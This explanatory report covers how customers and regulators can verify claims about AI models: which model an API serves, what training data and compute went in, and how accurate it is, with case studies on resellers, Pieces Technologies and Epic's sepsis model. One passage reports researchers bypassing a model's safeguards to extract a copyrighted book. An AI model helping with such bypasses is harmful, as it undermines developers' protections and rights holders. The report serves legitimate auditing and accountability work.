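A compressed version of a model is much harder to detect than a different model. Earlier researchers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with 80%. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers, programs that guess which model wrote a text, on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. When the classifiers had to tell an original from its compressed version, their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

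Model equality testing also did badly on the smaller models that Cai and colleagues compressed to 8 bits. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues found a higher median power, but their figure also covers watermarks and 4-bit compression, which may explain part of the gap.

Ordinary benchmarks do not help much in verifying which model is running. For example, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the original scored 78.2%.

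Other tests use different information:

| Test | What the tester needs | Does it detect compression? |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Thousands of sample answers from each candidate model | No |
| Model equality test | Answers from a trusted copy or official service | Sometimes |
| Rank-based test | A trusted copy on the tester's own computer | Often at 4 bits, seldom at 8 |
| Token probabilities | A service that reveals them, and earlier or trusted values | Usually |
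| Fingerprint | Sample answers from known models | Seldom |

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the rank-based test. The tester asks the service each question once and the trusted copy 100 times, then scores every answer by where its tokens rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens. If the models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the trusted copy's 100 scores. If the service's scores cluster at one end or in the middle across questions, the models probably differ. The test looks like normal traffic because it asks the service each question only once and can use ordinary customer questions.

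Zhu and colleagues rated each test from 0 to 1 by averaging its power over several levels of substitution. The rank-based test scored 0.39 to 0.64 at detecting 4-bit compression on three models, and the MMD test scored 0.21 to 0.63. Neither scored above 0.16 at detecting 8-bit compression. Both scored at least 0.75 at detecting hidden instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards.

Such comparisons can raise false alarms over small formatting differences. The MMD test flagged a service running Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the related problem of honest providers changing outputs through undocumented settings and default instructions. Its test looks for individual answers that would be unusual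 for the promised model, because a substitute model produces such answers, while the providers' changes shift all answers together.

Token probabilities give much more information than the text alone. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some services return the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" several times, average the probabilities for the reply's first token, and compare them with earlier averages. The method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service hourly for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

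Fingerprinting identifies the known model that a service most resembles. LLMmap, a widely used method, can distinguish 42 model versions with eight questions and over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services.

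*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from one-word answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number, color, animal and so on in four languages, at a cost of $34. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each favors different answers. When the threshold is set so that both error rates are equal, the method rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 services ran a substitute, a tester would catch about 46 of them but also wrongly flag about 69 honest services. A failed test is therefore a reason to test the service again before accusing it.

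A dishonest provider can defeat some of these tests, and Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a provider determined to deceive them.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of substitution concerns services that resell access to well-known models without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer does not sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs". They examined the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a commercial model used such a reseller. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 resellers and 187 academic papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals who did not properly identify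 themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints failed the LLMmap fingerprint check because their answers most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the right model, but only loosely. On two resellers, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

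In four of the 11 failures, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failed check does not always mean the customer got a cheaper model.

To measure the methods' error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. A 3% rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 genuine endpoints, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 11 flags. The error rate could still be higher on real services, where settings vary more than in a test setup.

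The largest drop in quality occurred even though the fingerprint matched the advertised model. Through the official service, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Through each of the three resellers, it scored about 37%, although LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash each time. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that the resellers ran the real model and switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

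The same endpoints also gave different safety results. Under one jailbreak method, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 on the resellers. A company that measured refusals through a reseller would have overestimated the official model's safety. Price had no clear relationship with the loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their test results apply only to three resellers during a few months, not to the other 14. A fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it, and a mismatch does not reveal the seller's intent. Passing both tests means only that neither found evidence of substitution. The study also excluded official services and documented distributors such as Microsoft Azure, from which a bank would be more likely to buy.

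### Asking the model

Asking a chatbot to identify itself is the simplest check, but the answer is weak evidence. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their compressed versions identity questions, 500 times each. The models typically named their family or developer, such as "Gemma" or "Google DeepMind", but gave no details. When the researchers asked directly about size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right, and many were refusals or invented figures.

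A model's answers about itself come mainly from its training and from the instructions its operator adds. Compression happens after training, so a model cannot learn from its training data that it was compressed. An operator such as a bank may also instruct its chatbot to use a name it chose for branding. Even if a model names the wrong developer, a common mistake in *Just Ask*, that is only a reason to properly test which model is running.

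### Proof with the seller's help

A seller can offer stronger evidence than any outside test, though the effort required varies widely. The easiest option, publishing a hash of the model file, takes almost no effort. People can use the hash to check a downloaded copy, but for an online service it only shows which file the seller claims to run.

A model's answers also depend on more than its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for commercial services, would have the seller commit to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Changing any of these would break the commitment.

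Another option is for the seller to share the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. With the seed, the settings and the model's weights, a checker can repeat the seller's calculation almost exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that over 98% of tokens matched in tests, and that the mismatches came from small rounding differences between machines. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. It requires no extra computation from the seller. The seller of a closed model will not give customers the weights, but an auditor bound to secrecy could do the check instead.

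Trusted hardware avoids this problem. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot secretly alter, and the chip can sign a statement of which software and weights are inside. The customer compares this statement with the published hash. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 8 billion parameters. The chip produced about 15% less text per second with a single request and about 3% less with 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. Customers must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the seller has to agree to use the hardware.

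Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust. The seller produces a mathematical proof that the model it committed to computed the answer, and the customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights. However, these proofs are slow to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists a proving time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is the time for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which yields about one token. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. Newer systems may be faster, but nobody appears to use such proofs for ordinary chat services.

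*TensorCommitments* proposes a compromise in which a proof takes about 0.1 seconds to generate and 12 milliseconds to verify. The method caught 96% of simulated attacks, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct, and the paper warns that partial checks can create a false sense of security. Of these methods, trusted hardware currently looks the most practical for a closed model such as model X.

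### When the model changes

A description that is accurate when the bank signs it can be wrong a month later if the model changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a small change to the model usually makes one of those words clearly more likely. They checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

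At least one of the eight was not secret. Together AI's public changelog shows that in January it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name while getting the new one.

Developers do not intend every change to a deployed model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A description of the model's weights would presumably still have been correct, but the answers were not what customers had tested. In the same year, three separate incidents changed the hidden instructions of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

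The Chinese and European rules and the 2011 US guidance all call for a fresh assessment or an updated file after important changes, but none appears to define how different a model's answers must be for a change to count as important. Companies are therefore largely left to decide this themselves.

The bank should repeat a test from the description after any change that could alter its result. New weights, stronger compression and new hidden instructions could all affect the chat's refusal rate, so the bank should measure that rate again after each of them. If the result no longer matches the description, the bank should issue a new version. Requiring a new version after every detectable change would be impractical, because the best tests can detect a single training step or a change of server software.

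As Bruckner explains, sellers often offer the same model under a dated name, which should always refer to the same weights, and a rolling name such as "latest", which moves to each new release. A bank that uses the rolling name can truthfully say it runs version 3 only until the next release.

### Testing the bank's first sentence

An applicant can do little to test the sentence. Applicants reach model X only through the bank's chat, where the bank's hidden instructions change the model's answers. A model equality test against model X without those instructions could therefore fail even if the bank were honest. A fingerprint might still identify the model, but probably not the version or whether anyone had compressed it.

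The bank's validators can send prompts to model X directly, without the hidden instructions. But if the weights are secret, their only reference is the seller's own service, so they cannot detect a substitution that began before their first test. They can save a set of answers when they validate the chat and compare new answers with them every week, which would catch many later changes. To show that version 3 was running from the start, they need evidence from the seller, such as signed statements from trusted hardware.

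"Unaltered" is the vaguest word in the sentence, because it could refer to the weights alone or also to compression, settings and instructions. The bank could instead write that the chat calls a named, dated version of model X from the seller's own service, that the bank adds instructions but has not trained the model further, and that its staff compare the answers each week with a sample saved at validation. Validators could check most of this against the chat's code, its request logs and the saved answers. The bank should also say that it relies on the seller's claim about what runs under that dated name.

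## Claims about training data and computing power

Even if the bank could prove that its chat runs version 3 of model X, it would not know what data the model was trained on, because the seller trained it on its own machines before the bank became a customer. The bank's second sentence, about the 1.2 million loan files used to train its scoring model, also describes past training, but the bank holds those records itself.

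All three regimes cover training data. A company filing in China gives its data sources, and the Chinese standard specifies the samples an assessor should draw from them. Under the US guidance, a bank's validators judge whether the data suit the model's purpose. The EU calls for a detailed account for the authorities and, for general-purpose models, a public summary of the training content. This summary gives the public more information about training data than any other document in the three regimes.

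### What the EU summary reveals

Providers must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they have to use. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the detail it requires depends on where the data came from:

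| Source of data | What the provider discloses | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of each large dataset, with a link | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video | Names of the rights holders and their works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | All other names |
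| Websites it crawled | Names of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services | The amount |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | The amount |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the provider used. If a provider trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the limit would be 150 billion tokens. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, contains roughly 25 billion tokens, so the provider could have used all of it without having to name it.

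Small companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a site not on the list, but does not require them to answer.

For the total amount of text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band, five in the middle and none at the bottom. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the top band, but so was an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The form also has no field for proportions. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that a provider that licensed a single dataset ticks the same box as one that trained almost entirely on licensed data.

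The Commission describes these limits as a balance between trade secrets and the interests of people such as copyright holders. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that a completed form would reveal little to competitors because the large developers all train on essentially the same public data. This seems plausible for lists of websites. The exact mix of sources could be more useful to a competitor, but the form does not require it.

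The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly. It does not check whether particular works were in the data, so a false answer that looks complete could easily go unnoticed.

### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It breaks the form into 242 items, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. A sufficient answer earns 1 point, a partly sufficient one 0.5 and a missing or incomprehensible one 0, and important items carry more weight. The items are used to calculate a "transparency" score, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a "usefulness" score, which covers whether people can find and understand it.

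One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so the scores do not come from two independent readings. The researchers could not see the training data, so the grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it said it trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about licensed data.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training data summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They cite press reports that Google and OpenAI were still working out what the rules required and that Mistral had not replied. The researchers found four labeled summaries, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The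 Phi-4 document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. One of its answers, that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", did not address the question.

The duty to publish already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suspected that companies were exploiting this gap. They argued that if small teams could complete the form, rich companies could too. Large companies, however, face more lawsuits over their data, which gives them a stronger reason to be vague.

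Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By August 7, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group in Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work had found 39 and thought about 20 were missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80 in early December. It had graded 64 of them and named another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. These are some of the grades:

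| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

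The most serious gap concerns websites. The form asks providers to list the sites they crawled, but by August the AI Accountability Lab had not found one that did. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but a reader cannot tell from Anthropic's summaries whether it did. Most providers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but did not give the version, which would let a publisher look up which of its pages were in the archive.

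Vague wording was also common. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which makes it unclear whether it used them on the model in question. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated September 2, 2026, applies its statements about the data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it may describe training that had not yet happened.

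Few providers have responded publicly to the grades. The Apertus team met the researchers, confirmed the problems they had found and promised to take them into account. The AI Office sent its August requests about copyright and, according to Mätzler, has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower may be the person most likely to expose a false summary, because employees can see data that outsiders cannot.

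### What an outsider can test

An outsider can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data by getting the model to reproduce it. If a model without internet access continues a novel word for word for several pages, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before refusing to continue.

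Extracting 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's model proves that Anthropic's training data contained the text, but does not show where Anthropic got it. Extracting only 4% from OpenAI's model does not show that OpenAI left the book out. The model may have seen the book and remembered little of it, or its safeguards may have stopped the researchers from extracting more.

Most texts leave weaker traces. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular item was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts each word of a text, because models tend to better predict texts they were trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five membership inference methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. In most cases the methods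 barely beat random guessing, because large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble texts inside it.

Stronger methods train many comparison models, some with the item and some without. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to models with up to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, the AUC for telling training texts from other texts stayed below 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Training enough comparison models for a leading commercial system would be far too expensive for an outsider.

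Before using a test to accuse a developer of training on a text, the accuser should know how often the test gives a positive result for models that were not trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, 2024) argues that existing tests cannot supply this error rate. Measuring it would require versions of the same model trained without the text, which only the developer can make. Researchers often use articles published after the model's training instead, but these mention newer events, so a test may appear to detect training data when it only detects an article's age.

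The same paper describes a sound alternative. Before publishing a page, an author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide in the page and keeps the other 999 secret. If the page was not in a model's training data, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will assign the published string the highest probability of the 1,000. The method cannot help with works that are already online, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

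An outsider can therefore sometimes prove that a model was trained on particular data, but can almost never prove that it wasn't. Even if every attempt to extract a book fails, the developer may still have used it. An outsider might be able to disprove a clear claim such as "We did not train on pirated books", but could not confirm it.

### Proof of training data

To support a claim of absence, a developer has to account for the whole training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol for this. A verifier, such as a regulator, gets access to the data and the model, and the two sides proceed as follows:

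1. The developer commits to a random seed before training. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer cannot choose a convenient order afterward.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. These saved versions are called checkpoints.
3. After training, the developer gives the verifier a "training transcript" with the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
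4. The verifier confirms that the starting weights and data order follow from the seed.
5. The verifier tests each checkpoint's memory. A model briefly predicts the data it has just seen unusually well, so data listed in the transcript but never used should stand out.
6. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

If every stretch leads from one checkpoint to the next using only the listed data, then no other data was used. But repeating every stretch would take as much computing power as the original training. Small amounts of extra data are the hardest to catch. If the developer secretly added pirated books in one of 100 stretches and the verifier repeats five at random, the verifier has only a 5% chance of picking that stretch, although the memory test may point to suspicious ones.

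Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. One obstacle to scaling up is that different chips round numbers differently, so an honest rerun does not give exactly the same weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this for small models by recording how the original chips rounded (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). Their reruns of a small GPT-2 matched exactly across several types of chip.

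Zero-knowledge proofs would spare the developer from showing anyone its data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces a proof for each training step. For an image model with 10 million parameters, each proof took about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. No large developer appears to have published such a proof for a leading model.

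### Estimating computing power

Claims about computing power are easier to check roughly, because they can be calculated from a few numbers. They matter most for the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the total includes all computing that adds to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Providers may choose how to estimate this total if they expect the estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

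One method uses the model's size and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to learn from the error. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the threshold.

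The other method starts from the hardware. Meta reports 30.84 million hours of use of Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. In practice, Meta's chips reached around 40% of that rate. Multiplying these figures and converting hours to seconds gives 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The two methods' results differ by about 16%. A false figure would have to be consistent with both the model's size and the chips' working hours.

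Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only that part. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Counting all its parameters would put it at six times the threshold.

The EU's public summary gives no parameter count and only a band for the number of tokens, so outsiders need other evidence to make this calculation. A model trained on exactly 10 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 167 billion parameters, but the top band has no upper limit. The research group Epoch AI makes estimates from published figures, reports about developers' chips and test results. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. It puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, partly on the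 basis of leaked details. GPT-4 would fall below the threshold if the true figure were less than about half that. Such estimates are good enough to identify a model far above the threshold, but a regulator would need the provider's records to settle a close case.

### What courts have uncovered

Lawsuits have revealed facts about training data that no public document contained. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's internal records and question its employees under oath. Authors who sued Anthropic learned this way that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge William Alsup set out the details in a June 2025 order, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained its models on various selections from its library, but the order did not establish which books had gone into which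 model.

Meta said Llama 3's training data came from "publicly available sources". Court records unsealed in January 2025 showed employees discussing the use of LibGen, a library of pirated books, and management's approval of it. Meta could defend the phrase because anyone could download from LibGen, but few readers would have guessed that it covered pirated books. Meta won a ruling that its training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but the court records remained public.

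Courts can also find that the evidence no longer exists. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 without describing their contents. Records unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted both. OpenAI said it did so because it no longer used them.

A court can obtain the records only if somebody sues, and the process usually takes years. Much of the evidence stays confidential, and a settlement may end the inquiry early. So far, the lawsuits have not led developers to disclose more in their summaries. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries listed none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

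### Testing the bank's second sentence

The statement "The bank trained the scoring model on 1.2 million of its own loan files from 2015 to 2024" is already more precise than most of what AI companies publish about their training data. It gives a number, a source and a period, each of which could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which Open Future quotes, mentions public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and trainers, a description that would fit almost any commercial chatbot.

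Applicants cannot check any of these claims. The EU's public summary does not cover the scoring model, and applicants can learn nothing about the loan files from a single credit decision. The bank's validators, however, can count the files and compare a random sample with the bank's accounts to check that the loans existed.

They can also train the model again, which takes minutes or hours for a typical credit-scoring model but would be infeasible for model X. If the bank used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for credit scores, the same files and settings should give the same model to many decimal places. Leaving out a few thousand files would normally change it, so a match is strong evidence that the bank used these files and no others. If the bank did not save the exact data and code, the validators cannot run this test and have to rely on the bank's records of the training.

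Even a perfect match leaves questions about the wording. "Own" might include loans that the bank bought from another lender. The sentence also omits how many loans the bank made in those ten years. If it made 1.5 million, a reader should know why it left out 300,000. If the model predicts default within a year, the data ended too early to show the outcomes of many loans from late 2024. The bank could fix these problems by stating the exact number of files, the rule for selecting them and the date it recorded each outcome, and by keeping a hash of the final dataset for its validators.

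## Claims about accuracy and performance

The bank's third sentence, "The scoring model ranks borrowers by risk with an AUC of 0.81", is easier to check than a claim about past training because the bank's validators can run the model again.

An accuracy claim can be checked only if the description gives the metric, the people or cases in the test, the date and the conditions. A chatbot described as "98% accurate" may have answered 98% of all questions correctly, or 98% of those it did not refuse. A checker who assumes the wrong metric will get a different number, but this does not disprove the claim.

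### Testing a 2% error rate

Suppose the bank also stated that its chat gets a loan's terms wrong in 2% of answers. A validator reads 500 randomly chosen answers and finds 20 errors, where a 2% rate would produce about 10. If the rate is 2% and the errors are independent, the probability of exactly k errors is:

P(k) = C(500, k) × 0.02<sup>k</sup> × 0.98<sup>500 − k</sup>

C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 500. The probabilities for 20 or more errors sum to 0.0031, or about 1 in 320, so the validator has good grounds to reject the claim. The measured error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 6.1%.

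A smaller test would have provided much weaker evidence. Two errors in 50 answers is also a 4% error rate, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would make at least two errors in 26% of such tests.

The bank's own figure may also come from a small test. If its staff found 2 errors in 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and the two results would not conflict. A description should therefore give the number of errors and cases, not just the percentage. The validator should also look at the errors. If all 20 concern the same mortgage, they are closer to one mistake repeated 20 times, and the figure of 1 in 320 overstates the evidence.

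### The rule of three

Very low error rates require much larger tests. If each case goes wrong with probability p, a test of n cases finds no errors with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible after an error-free test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a test of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, a company needs about 300,000 cases without an error, or about 474,000 cases in total if it finds one.

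Disproving such a claim can take far fewer cases. If the true error rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one error in 1,000 cases is about 1%, so a customer who finds one that early has reason to doubt the claim.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a statement the model made up. In 2024 the company settled with the Texas attorney general, who had alleged that the product was less accurate than advertised. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

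By the rule of three, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. It had enough summaries, having recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million, but someone has to compare each one with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

*Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the attorney general's office concluded the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals. Pieces agreed to give accurate information about its products and to ensure that hospital staff knew how far to rely on them, but it objected strongly to the press release. In a statement quoted by Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company said the settlement concerned only how it reported its hallucination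 rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry had no common scale for how severe a hallucination is.

That last point is true of many AI products, but it makes the advertised rate harder to defend. Two doctors who disagree about what counts as "severe" will count different numbers of errors in the same summaries. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in about 5,000 summaries. The settlement does not appear to have produced a public figure for the true rate.

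### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case of an outside test contradicting a developer's accuracy figure involves a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, offered the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its information sheet.

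*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against past records from the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations.

The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it did little to help doctors find cases they were overlooking.

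Chance cannot explain the gap, and Epic's sample was large. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters. The two sides differed mainly in what they counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. Wong, Otles and colleagues used a definition closer to the one used by US public health authorities. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

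The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the product. The calibration objection is weak if Epic meant only rescaling the scores, because that leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. Retraining the model on local patients could have improved both.

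Epic adopted that remedy in 2022, when it released a second version of the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Epic also switched to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

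Epic's figures for the new version have proved much more accurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. On the same patients, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four health systems had trained the new version on local data, so the results may not apply to hospitals that don't. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

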